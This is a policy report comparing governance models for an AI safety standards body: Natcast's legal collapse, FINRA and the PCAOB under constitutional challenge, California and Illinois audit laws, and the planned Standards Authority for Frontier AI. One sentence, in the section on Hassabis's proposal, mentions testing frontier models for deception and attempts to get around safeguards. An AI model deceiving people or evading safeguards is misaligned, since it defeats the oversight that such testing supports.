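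Tax status matters more for the AI Safety Fund. A private foundation that gives to an industry association must make sure the money serves a charitable purpose and supervise how the association spends it. Giving to a public charity involves less work. If the members wanted to raise much more from philanthropists, they would probably do better to put the fund in a separate charity.

The members could also give the Forum more authority without changing its tax status. They could add outside directors, require members to report serious faults, and expel any firm that refused, as the American chemical industry's association can. Antitrust law would be a harder obstacle than tax law, because an expelled developer could argue that its rivals had acted together to harm it. Three of the members apparently prefer to set up a separate standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and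 Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, describes the planned body as modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers.

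## Natcast, a research nonprofit set up at a government's request

Natcast was a nonprofit set up to run a national research centre for computer chips. Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, which its members founded and fund through dues, it depended on the US Commerce Department for both its founding and its money. It closed in September 2025, less than two years after its incorporation, because a new administration decided that the department never had the power to create it.

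### How the department found an operator

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $11 billion for semiconductor research and required the Secretary of Commerce to "establish" a National Semiconductor Technology Center in collaboration with the Secretary of Defense. The centre was to develop and prototype advanced chips, train workers and set up an investment fund for start-ups. Congress wanted a consortium of public and private bodies, but it did not name an operator or mention a new corporation.

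The department decided that an independent nonprofit should run the centre. In April 2023 it published its plans and asked the public to nominate people for a selection committee. The department picked five members, who chose the first trustees and announced their names in October. The trustees then incorporated the nonprofit in Delaware. The department said that the committee and the trustees would act independently of it.

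In practice the Commerce Department stayed closely involved, according to *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Commerce gave the trustees a 249-page guidebook that told them to form a Delaware nonstock corporation and apply for 501(c)(3) status. The guidebook also included a draft certificate of incorporation, draft bylaws and more than a dozen internal policies, and the trustees adopted much of this with few changes. One trustee had been a senior adviser to the Secretary of Commerce and had reportedly helped choose the committee that later chose her.

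### What the department controlled

In early 2024 Natcast and four federal agencies signed the Department of Commerce's *Consortium Agreement to Establish the National Semiconductor Technology Center*. The agreement set up a steering committee with seven votes. Commerce had three, the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation had one each, and the last was for someone from the private sector. Natcast would design the process for choosing that person, but the Secretary of Commerce had to approve the choice. Natcast's chief executive attended without a vote.

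| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| First trustees | The selection committee, whose members Commerce had chosen |
| Later trustees | The agreement set no rule |
| Yearly strategic plan | Natcast drafted it; the steering committee approved or changed it by majority vote |
| Categories of member | Natcast proposed them; the steering committee approved or changed them by majority vote |
| Types of membership fee | Natcast, after the steering committee had commented |
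| Funding orders above $25 million | Commerce and Natcast, after the steering committee had commented |
| Changes to the agreement | The four agencies, without Natcast's consent |
| Closing the centre | The Secretaries of Commerce and Defense, if both agreed |

If the committee had not approved the strategic plan by 15 days before the end of Natcast's financial year, the Secretary of Commerce could approve it alone. The committee started with six votes and needed four for a majority, so Commerce's three members could block a plan until the decision passed to their Secretary. At SEMATECH, by contrast, the member firms had votes on the board but the Pentagon's representative did not.

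The consortium agreement committed no money. A separate funding agreement committed the money and took priority if the two conflicted. Commerce and Natcast signed the long-term version on 16 January 2025, four days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. It made up to $7.4 billion available, and the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick announces $7.4 billion in cuts to Biden-era CHIPS funding dispenser* (2025) reported that the money was expected to last until 2034.

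The new Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, described the terms critically in his *Natcast CEO Letter* (2025). The department had to make advance payments every year and whenever Natcast reached certain milestones. Government contracts normally let the government withdraw "for convenience", without showing that the other side broke the contract, but this one allowed termination only for certain reasons and under certain procedures. The earlier consortium agreement had named one such reason, Natcast's failure to perform its side of the funding agreement.

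However, a former trustee said the department could veto any Natcast programme (Zhang, 2025, *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*). So the department could block Natcast's work much more easily than it could end the contract.

### Members who could advise but not vote

Natcast offered two levels of membership. Core membership was for chip companies, universities and laboratories that did semiconductor research or worked in the industry. Core members could apply for research grants, join projects and use the centre's facilities. They would pay extra for these facilities, design tools and some joint projects. Affiliate membership was for organisations such as investors, training bodies and law firms. Affiliates received reports, invitations to events and access to workforce programmes.

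Affiliates paid a flat fee that depended on their type of organisation, according to Natcast's brochure *Affiliate Membership*. Natcast set out the exact terms and fees in the membership agreement it sent to eligible applicants. Members needed a meaningful presence in the United States.

The brochure called the centre "a member-driven consortium", but the listed benefits of membership did not include voting rights. Core members could be considered for a technical board that advised on research, and both kinds of member for a board that advised on training. A member firm's representative might have had a vote only by holding the single private-sector seat on the steering committee. Even so, 200 companies and academic institutions registered, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026). They presumably cared more about grants and equipment than about governance.

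### The department withdraws the money

Natcast's work slowed as soon as the new administration took office. One of Zhang's sources said the department's leaders withheld the approvals Natcast needed for its research agenda, new grants, investment fund and three planned research facilities.

On 25 August 2025 Lutnick wrote to Natcast's chief executive, Deirdre Hanford, that the previous administration had created Natcast illegally. He said the funding agreement had therefore been void from the start and the Department of Commerce would not honour it. The department announced that one of its agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would run the centre instead. Lutnick also called Natcast a "slush fund" for supporters of the previous president, Joe Biden, and pointed out that many of its executives had worked for the department or advised it.

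Most of the $7.4 billion that news reports described Lutnick as clawing back had never left the government. The Office of Legal Counsel put the amount Natcast had drawn at $50 million. GAO found that the department recovered most of what it had paid out, but that $64.1 million had already gone to third parties for costs such as leases. That is more than the total the Office of Legal Counsel gave, perhaps because the two figures cover different agreements or dates.

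Natcast laid off its staff and stopped operating the following month. An $825 million award for a research facility in Albany, where SEMATECH was last based, was also cancelled. SEMATECH's members had matched its federal grants and kept it going when the grants ended, but nearly all of Natcast's funding was still due to come from the department.

### The Government Corporation Control Act

Congress passed the Government Corporation Control Act in 1945, after an inquiry into agencies that used corporations to do government business. These corporations spent federal money with little supervision from Congress. Agencies often formed them under state law, which made federal work subject to state rules. The act now allows an agency to establish or acquire a corporation "to act as an agency" only if a federal law specifically authorises it.

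The Office of Legal Counsel first asked whether Congress had authorised Natcast. Congress had told the department to establish a centre, not a corporation. Elsewhere in the same legislation, it had expressly told the Secretary of Energy to establish a nonprofit foundation, so the office inferred that Congress would have said so if it had wanted a corporation to run the chip centre. This argument is probably the strongest part of the opinion.

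The department's defence therefore depended on the claim that private citizens, not the department, had founded Natcast. The office examined the founders' links to the department, the help they received from it, and its influence on the corporation's documents. In 2000, the office had approved an agreement between NASA and a company whose private founders had no connection with NASA, received no encouragement from it and wrote their own bylaws. Natcast differed on all three points. The office concluded that the department had established Natcast, even though someone else had signed the papers, and that this would be true even if the department had given up all control afterwards.

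The office also had to decide whether Natcast acted as an agency. It considered who had created the corporation, what it was for, who funded it and how far the government controlled it, and concluded that Natcast "certainly" met the test.

The same office had earlier told the department informally that the plan complied with the act, but warned that the question was close. That advice relied on the office's 2006 opinion about a foundation that would distribute money from a trade settlement with Canada. There, too, the government was to choose a group of private citizens who would choose the directors, and the office had thought this probably did not amount to establishing a corporation. In 2025 it said that those remarks were wrong, and that they had never been binding because the foundation was clearly not going to act as an agency.

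Lutnick's claim that the funding agreement was void went further than the opinion's main conclusions, which dealt with how the department had created Natcast. In a footnote, the office wrote only that an unlawful creation "could, under certain circumstances" affect the validity of contracts with Natcast. The difference mattered because, if the agreement was valid, the department could not end it for convenience and needed one of the permitted reasons. Natcast does not appear to have sued, so no court has ruled on the opinion or Lutnick's claim.

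### What Natcast's defenders said

Natcast does not seem to have published its own legal defence. Five people who had served on its board or overseen it for federal agencies told Zhang anonymously that its founders had made it independent so that it could pursue long-term research without depending on each year's budget. Some cited imec, a Belgian chip research centre that was fully government-funded when it began in 1984 but received 75 per cent of its budget from industry by 2024.

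This explains why an independent body might be useful, but it does not answer the objection that Congress had not authorised one. Natcast's best legal argument was probably that it had relied on the earlier advice. The Office of Legal Counsel gave this argument little weight because some of Natcast's leaders had helped the department create the organisation and presumably knew the risk.

Zhang's sources also disagreed about whether the department had too much control over Natcast or too little. The Office of Legal Counsel noted that significant continuing control might raise a separate problem under the 1945 act, while too little might mean the government had unconstitutionally handed its powers to a private body.

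The defenders had better reason to doubt that the replacement would do what Congress had asked. In April 2026 the department issued a charter under which it would run the centre itself. A month later, officials told GAO that they had not yet discussed the centre with the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, although the law requires all three to take part. GAO concluded in August that the change had led to the loss of at least two years of planning, and that the department still had no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements. The department agreed to write one.

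Meanwhile, the department has been using the research money to invest in individual companies. By mid-2026 it had made three awards totaling $900 million, and each company had agreed to give it equity in return. In October it announced final awards to four more firms for research on power semiconductors, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026).

### Statute, agency decision or grant

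Congress can avoid the problem that ended Natcast by authorising a corporation in statute. It directed the Secretary of Agriculture by statute to establish a nonprofit, the Foundation for Food and Agriculture Research, and it created the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of public companies, in the same way. A new administration cannot argue that such a body lacks authority from Congress, but Congress may still stop funding it.

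Natcast's only legal basis was the department's reading of a statute that never mentioned it. When a new Secretary read the statute differently, he could withdraw the centre and the funding without asking Congress. He did not dissolve the Delaware corporation, and in principle Natcast could have continued on its members' fees, but it had not had time to build up that income.

A grant to an established nonprofit proved no safer than Natcast's contract. In January 2025 the department awarded $285 million to the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) to run an institute that would develop virtual models of chip production. The department ended the award for convenience that December, saying that it did not fit the administration's priorities. It did not need to claim that SRC was unlawful. The institute closed two months later, and SRC survived but laid off more than two-thirds of its staff.

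Rival AI developers would run little risk under the 1945 act if they founded a shared body themselves, wrote its bylaws and chose its directors. Informal encouragement from officials does not usually make a corporation the government's creation. The risk would be much greater if a department planned the body, picked the people who chose its board and asked it to carry out the department's own duties. In that case the founders should ask Congress for specific authority before relying on the department's money.

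## FINRA and the PCAOB, private bodies with powers from statute

Like Natcast, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) are nonprofit corporations. But each draws its power from an act of Congress, which Natcast did not have, and each can put a firm out of business. FINRA oversees stockbrokers, and three AI developers are modeling their planned standards body on it. The PCAOB oversees the auditors of public companies. Both answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets.

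### How each body got its power

In 1938 Congress let associations of brokers register with the SEC and police their own members. One association registered the following year, and in 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA. FINRA is a Delaware nonstock corporation and, for tax purposes, an industry association like the Frontier Model Forum. Unlike the Forum's members, FINRA's generally have to belong. With narrow exceptions, federal law bars a firm from trading securities for the public unless it belongs to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one open to ordinary brokers. Until 1983, brokers could choose direct supervision by the SEC instead.

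Congress created the PCAOB in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Auditors had largely policed themselves until then. Now a firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit an American public company. The act defines the PCAOB as a private nonprofit corporation, not a government agency.

Neither body has Natcast's problem under the Government Corporation Control Act, because brokers founded FINRA's predecessor and Congress expressly authorised the PCAOB.

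| | FINRA | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|
| Board | 16 to 25 governors, most of them part-time | Five full-time members |
| Who chooses the board | Member firms elect seven governors; the board fills most other seats | The SEC appoints all five |
| Yearly income | More than $1 billion | About $400 million budgeted for 2025 |
| Who pays | Member firms | Mostly public companies, with a smaller share from brokers |
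| Where fines go | To FINRA | To scholarships for accounting students |

FINRA's bylaws require more governors from outside the industry than from within it. Small firms elect three of the industry governors, mid-sized firms one and large firms three, so the largest brokers cannot outvote everyone else. The government appoints none of FINRA's governors. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members after consulting the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve. Exactly two of the five must be or have been certified public accountants, and none may take a share of an accounting firm's profits while serving.

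### Membership fees and a compulsory charge

FINRA charges its members fees based on their revenue, number of registered staff and trading volume. It also keeps the fines it collects, which could tempt it to punish firms for the money, although it says it does not consider fines when setting staff pay.

The PCAOB gets most of its money from public companies, which it does not regulate. Each year it works out how much it needs and divides most of the bill among them in proportion to their market value, exempting the smallest. Suppose it needs $350 million from companies worth $50 trillion in all. A company worth $100 billion would owe 0.2 per cent, or $700,000, and one worth $500 million would owe $3,500. The PCAOB's rules forbid an auditor to sign a clean opinion on the accounts of a company whose bill is overdue.

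Membership fees come from the firms under inspection, which can complain about the cost and vote for governors who agree with them. The PCAOB is instead funded by a compulsory charge on companies that have no vote on its board, and the auditors it inspects cannot cut its income by withholding dues. The SEC, which supervises the PCAOB, can cut that income because it must approve the budget every year. For 2026 it approved about $362 million, roughly 9 per cent less than the year before.

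### How the SEC approves rules

FINRA must file nearly every new rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC normally has 45 days to approve the rule, reject it or open a longer review, and the whole process can take at most 240 days. If the SEC misses its deadline, the rule counts as approved. Fee changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

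The PCAOB follows much the same procedure for its auditing standards. In both cases, experts close to the industry write the first draft and a public agency decides whether it becomes binding. The Interior Department also adopted standards that the American Petroleum Institute had written, but the institute had no duty to seek approval for a standard before publishing it. The SEC's duty to review every rule makes it harder for a weak standard to become law unnoticed, though the review depends on the SEC having staff who understand the subject.

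### From inspection to sanction

FINRA examines its members on a cycle that depends on how risky it considers them. Examiners refer serious breaches to FINRA's enforcement department, which can demand documents and testimony from any member. Most firms settle. If a firm contests the charges, a hearing officer employed by FINRA hears the case, usually with two panellists from the industry. The firm can then appeal to a FINRA council, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court of appeals. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm and bar an individual from the industry.

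The PCAOB inspects an audit firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years otherwise. Inspectors pick individual audits and check the firm's work. The PCAOB publishes the errors they find, but it keeps its criticisms of the firm's quality controls private for a year, and permanently if the firm fixes the problems in that time. INPO also relies on private criticism, but the PCAOB can publish its criticisms if the firm doesn't fix the problems.

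For serious breaches, the PCAOB can fine an auditor or revoke its registration. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million after staff shared answers to internal training tests and the firm misled investigators about it. An auditor can appeal to the SEC and then to a court.

An auditor's appeal to the SEC automatically suspends a PCAOB sanction unless the SEC orders otherwise. An appeal to the SEC also suspends most FINRA sanctions, but under FINRA's own rules it does not suspend an expulsion or a bar, so a broker could lose its business before any public official has looked at the case.

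### *Free Enterprise Fund* and the power to remove

After a critical inspection, a small Nevada accounting firm, Beckstead and Watts, challenged the PCAOB together with the Free Enterprise Fund, a nonprofit the firm belonged to. They argued that the Constitution requires the president to control officials who exercise executive power, and that the president could not control the PCAOB's members. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), both sides accepted that the PCAOB was part of the government for constitutional purposes, whatever the statute called it.

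The SEC could remove a PCAOB member only for serious misconduct or an unjustified failure to enforce the law. The Supreme Court assumed that the president, in turn, could remove an SEC commissioner only for good cause. A president who thought a PCAOB member was doing a bad job could therefore not dismiss the member, or dismiss the commissioners for disagreeing with him. The court held, by five votes to four, that combining these two layers of protection was unconstitutional.

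The court struck out the limits on removal and left the rest of the statute in force, so the PCAOB kept its staff, funding and powers. The court also upheld the SEC's right to appoint the members. But the SEC can now dismiss a member at will, and in 2021 it removed the chair, William Duhnke. Each new administration can therefore change the PCAOB's leadership once it controls the SEC.

Congress could also abolish the PCAOB. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have moved the board's duties to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian advised that the proposal did not belong in a budget bill, and Congress left it out of the final act.

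### *Alpine* and the power to expel

In 2022 a FINRA hearing panel ordered that Alpine Securities, a small brokerage, be expelled and pay customers more than $2.3 million, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *Court of Appeals partially Rules in Favor of Alpine Securities*. While Alpine was appealing, FINRA accused it of repeating the same conduct and began a faster proceeding that could have expelled it at once. Alpine sued to stop the faster proceeding.

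Alpine made two alternative arguments, as Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains. The first was that if FINRA was private, Congress had given it too much government power. This argument relies on the *private nondelegation doctrine*, which allows a private body to help administer the law only if a public agency supervises it. The second was that if FINRA was part of the government, its hearing officers had not been appointed as the Constitution requires.

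FINRA argued in its *Alpine FINRA D.C. Cir. Brief* (2023) that it was not part of the government under the test in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995). Under that test, a corporation is part of the government if the government created it by special law for public purposes and keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The PCAOB closely fits that description, but FINRA does not, because brokers founded it and no government official chooses its board.

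In November 2024, the D.C. Circuit gave Alpine a limited victory in *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc*. FINRA could continue its proceeding, but it could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to seek review had run out. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court reasoned that an expelled broker has to close its securities business, and a later SEC ruling cannot undo the closure. The SEC can order FINRA to return a fine, but it cannot bring back customers and staff who have left. The majority thought later review was usually enough for other sanctions, according to Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together*.

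All three judges agreed that Alpine should have that protection. Judge Justin Walker also wanted to halt the whole proceeding. Shumaker's *FINRA Under Fire* describes Walker's view that investigating, prosecuting and making the first ruling in a case are executive powers, which only officers accountable to the president may use. If the Supreme Court adopted that view, FINRA could hardly continue in its present form.

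The court ruled at an early stage of the case, so it decided only what Alpine was likely to prove. It did not settle Alpine's main constitutional claims, as Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) noted.

### The lawsuits since *Alpine*

In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Justice Department had called it an "especially poor vehicle for review", partly because Alpine had already won on expulsion, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* reports that the department opposed the petition without defending FINRA's structure, which leaves it free to attack that structure later.

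The case returned to the district court, where Judge Beryl Howell dismissed most of the remaining claims in April 2026. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reports that she found FINRA to be a private organisation subject to SEC review. Alpine and another broker also claimed a right to a jury trial, but Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that they would have to raise that claim directly in an appeals court.

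The jury claims rely on *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), where the Supreme Court held that people have a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties against them for fraud. Eric Smith, the owner of a consulting firm, used the case to challenge a FINRA ban and an order to repay $130,000. The Sixth Circuit ruled against him on procedural grounds in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Sanctions Upheld Against Consultant Seeking Jury Trial* (2026). The court did not decide whether *Jarkesy* applies to penalties first imposed by a private body.

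That same week, a federal court in North Carolina dismissed a suit by Frank Black, a broker whom FINRA had fined and barred for life. His lawyers announced the result in Pacific Legal Foundation's *Court agrees FINRA is unconstitutional but dismisses case on timing* (2026). But the court lacked jurisdiction, so it could not make a binding decision on FINRA's structure. Bloomberg Law's *SEC, Finra Sidestep Broker Challenge as Judge Defers to 4th Cir* (2026) reported that it left the matter to the appeals court already hearing Black's case. Another brokerage, Boustead, has sued on five constitutional theories, including bias in FINRA's hearings. FINRA has won most of these cases so far, but largely on timing and procedure, so its wins are weak evidence of how the Supreme Court would rule on whether FINRA is constitutional.

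### What the rulings mean for an AI body

The Constitution would barely affect a voluntary AI body. If five developers founded one and expelled a member, that firm could still sell its models, and it could sue for breach of the founding agreement or under antitrust law. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange made its members cut their private telephone lines to a Texas dealer and would not tell him why. The Supreme Court held the exchange liable under the Sherman Act, stressing that the dealer had received no notice or hearing. A voluntary AI body should therefore tell a developer what it is accused of and hear its answer before punishing it, although fair procedure alone would not make every expulsion lawful. FINRA has more protection from antitrust suits, because courts have held that close SEC supervision displaces antitrust law for much of what it does.

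*Alpine* would matter if a law required developers to belong to a safety body before releasing a powerful model. If the body expelled a developer after finding that it had hidden dangerous test results, the developer would have to withdraw its model at once and might lose most of its customers within weeks. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, a public agency would probably have to review the expulsion before it took effect. Congress would need to name that agency and staff it with people who can judge the evidence.

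Waiting for review could be dangerous if the model was already helping people carry out cyberattacks. Under the PCAOB's statute, the SEC can lift the automatic hold on a sanction. Congress could similarly put every expulsion on hold during an appeal but let the agency lift the hold within days in an emergency. Congress could also give the agency its own power to stop a release, which would leave the private body to investigate and recommend.

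*Free Enterprise Fund* would matter if Congress created the AI body and officials appointed its board. A court would probably treat the body as part of the government, so Congress could not protect its directors from removal as strongly as it tried to protect the PCAOB's. Developers who wanted the body to outlast a change of administration might therefore prefer to found it themselves, as brokers did, and seek statutory powers later. They would then face the question, left unresolved in *Alpine*, of how much power a private body may have.

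### What three state laws let private auditors do

Congress has given no private body such powers over AI. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that several bipartisan bills would require independent audits or testing before release, but none has become law. Illinois and California have passed their own laws, and both states rely on private auditors.

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a process by January 2028 for designating expert auditors as *independent verification organisations*. Nonprofits, companies and universities can apply. A designated organisation assesses the risks of AI systems and may charge the developer a market rate, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. After its first year, it must report annually to the agency and the legislature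 on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence.

Developers don't have to use one, and doing so gives them only modest help in court. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Earlier versions of the bill would have given private bodies much more influence. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the attorney general would originally have designated private organisations to certify models and withdraw certificates. Certification would first have given a developer a defence against liability, and in a later version a presumption that it had taken reasonable care. The power to withdraw this protection would have given the organisations real power over developers, even though certification was voluntary. Legislators then replaced the plan with a state commission, which would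 have written minimum and advanced standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also dropped the commission before passing the bill, and the office of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes the result as a voluntary framework.

AB 1405, which became law on the same day, regulates the auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 anyone who sells or conducts an audit of an AI system's controls for compliance with California law must first register with the same agency. An auditor must keep its records for ten years and tell the client what it could not check. It may not audit anything it designed for the client, or assign anyone who worked on the subject of the audit at the client's firm in the previous 12 months. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, but only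 after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The auditor reports to its client and cannot fine the client or stop a release.

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit rule to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The auditor must check whether the developer has met the act's requirements, which include following its own published safety framework. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict the auditor's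 notes.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor can't penalize violations it finds. Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Large developers must also pay their share of the cost of administering the act. This resembles the PCAOB's compulsory charge, but the money goes to a state agency.

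None of the three laws creates a chartered body. SB 813 comes closest, because the state gives selected private organisations official status and can revoke it. These organisations get no exclusive territory, no guaranteed income and no power over a firm that declines to hire them.

A shared body that developers own or control would also struggle to do this work for its own members. Under SB 813, the agency must consider whether an applicant is free of the assessed firm's control, which would be hard to show with a board of members' representatives. Illinois bars an audit if either party has a financial interest in the other. That seems to exclude a jointly owned company, since each developer would own part of its auditor. It is less clear whether the bar covers a nonprofit that depends on the developer's dues. Under AB 1405, a body that designed a safeguard for a member could not then audit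 it. Members could still use the shared body to develop tests and pay unrelated auditors to apply them.

Illinois law could also make a shared body's standards enforceable. The act requires a developer's framework to explain how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and penalises a developer that does not follow its framework. If a developer promised in its framework to run a shared body's test before every release and then skipped it, the attorney general could seek a penalty, even though the body had no legal power.

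### CalCompute, a state research consortium

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), best known for its safety reporting rules, also provides for a consortium inside the Government Operations Agency to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for safe and ethical AI research. Many university researchers cannot afford to run experiments on large models, and a public cluster would let them do so without asking a developer for computing time.

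The consortium has 14 seats. The head of the agency chooses eight members: four from universities and national laboratories, and four technical experts. The speaker of the Assembly chooses three labour representatives, and a Senate committee chooses three people from groups such as consumer advocates and ethicists. AI developers have no reserved seats and owe no dues.

The consortium must deliver a plan for the cluster's cost, governance and funding by 1 January 2027, and then dissolves. The act gives preference to placing the cluster within the University of California, which could accept private donations for it. Using an established university would spare the state from founding a new corporation, and the university's researchers would not depend on developers for their jobs. CalCompute has a legal basis, which Natcast lacked, but its funding is not guaranteed because the act makes the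 scheme conditional on a separate appropriation.

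## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a private body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to set safety standards for the most capable AI models. The plan began in July 2026 as a proposal for a body under federal supervision, and the three companies took it over after a White House executive order stalled. As of early December, no launch, incorporation papers or appointments appear to be public. Without federal supervision, the authority would have less protection from antitrust suits than FINRA and could not make developers join.

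### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed that the United States establish a standards body modelled on FINRA. The government would oversee it, and the industry would probably provide most of its funding. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and run.

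The body would choose a set of benchmarks and treat any model that scored above certain thresholds as a frontier model. If the threshold were 70 points, a start-up whose model scored 65 could release it freely, while a developer whose model scored 75 would share it with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would then test how much the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It would also look for signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards.

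Developers would advise on the first tests. Hassabis wanted the body to write its own tests later and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass without making it safer.

Developers would share their models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. If the risks became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis hoped to have the body running "before year-end".

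The heads of the other two companies favoured different models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release from the first day, like the one that certifies aircraft. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hassabis's proposal still gained support quickly. Fortune (2026) listed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among its backers, and Eastland and Cook, in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, reported praise from Altman and Elon Musk.

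### How the White House plan stalled

The administration was already working on something similar. Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy noted for the Council on Foreign Relations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it. According to Eastland and Cook, the plan would have created an independent AI regulator that reported to the SEC.

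Developers had a practical reason to welcome a regulator. In June the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its models, and OpenAI had made significant changes to a new model at the government's request. Both companies thought the government had gone too far. A permanent body with published tests would at least tell them in advance what the government expected.

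An executive order would have been a weak legal basis for such a body. The SEC supervises FINRA under a securities statute, and only Congress could make membership compulsory for AI developers, as it did for brokers. If officials had founded the corporation themselves, the plan might also have broken the law that the Justice Department said Natcast's creation had violated.

The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation. According to Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, progress on the order had reportedly stopped by 28 August.

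Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Musk had each spoken separately to President Trump, according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. They worried about who would run the body and feared that it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also preferred the administration's existing light-touch approach. Musk had apparently changed his mind since July. Trump did not agree to set up the body.

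He had also promised, in an executive order issued just over a month before Independence Day, that the government would not require permits or advance clearance for new models (National Law Review, *Tug of War*, 2026). The compulsory tests that Hassabis wanted later would conflict with that promise, although voluntary testing could fit with it.

The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to find consensus in the industry before the government became involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. This condition gave any large opponent, such as Meta or Nvidia, something close to a veto, since it could keep the government out by continuing to object.

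### What the three companies have planned

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body among themselves before Amodei publicly called on 12 September for coordination on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on one with the other two, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported.

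Most public information about the plan comes from a story The Information published on 24 September, based on unnamed sources. Stan wrote that her own outlet had not verified the story. OpenAI's statement makes it fairly certain that the project exists, but the details below are much less certain.

| | Hassabis's proposal, July | The companies' plan, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Federal oversight | Yes | None at the start |
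| Testing before release | By the body, with federal agencies and national laboratories for security risks | By outside organisations, with the authority's support; in-house testing under debate |
| Auditors | The body could encourage independent auditors | The authority would set their qualifications |
| After release | Developers would work with the body on critical flaws | Guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents |
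| Legal form | A public-private partnership or self-regulatory organisation | Modelled on FINRA; nothing more specific |
| Members | Any developer with a frontier model | Not public |
| Board and votes | Seats for independent experts and open-source representatives; no voting rule | Not public |
| Funding | Mostly from industry | Not public |
| Sanctions | Eventually, no US release without passing the tests | Not public |

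The authority would also define how developers' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice. For example, if a firm promises to test every model "before deployment", it may be unclear whether use by its own staff counts as deployment. A common definition would let outsiders check whether firms that made the same promise had done the same thing.

The largest open question about the authority's work is whether it should test models itself. Some members of the working group want it to, because they think the federal testing centre lacks the resources to examine frontier models thoroughly. In-house testing would require secure computers, specialist staff and access to several competitors' unreleased models, and could make it harder for the authority to qualify as an industry association.

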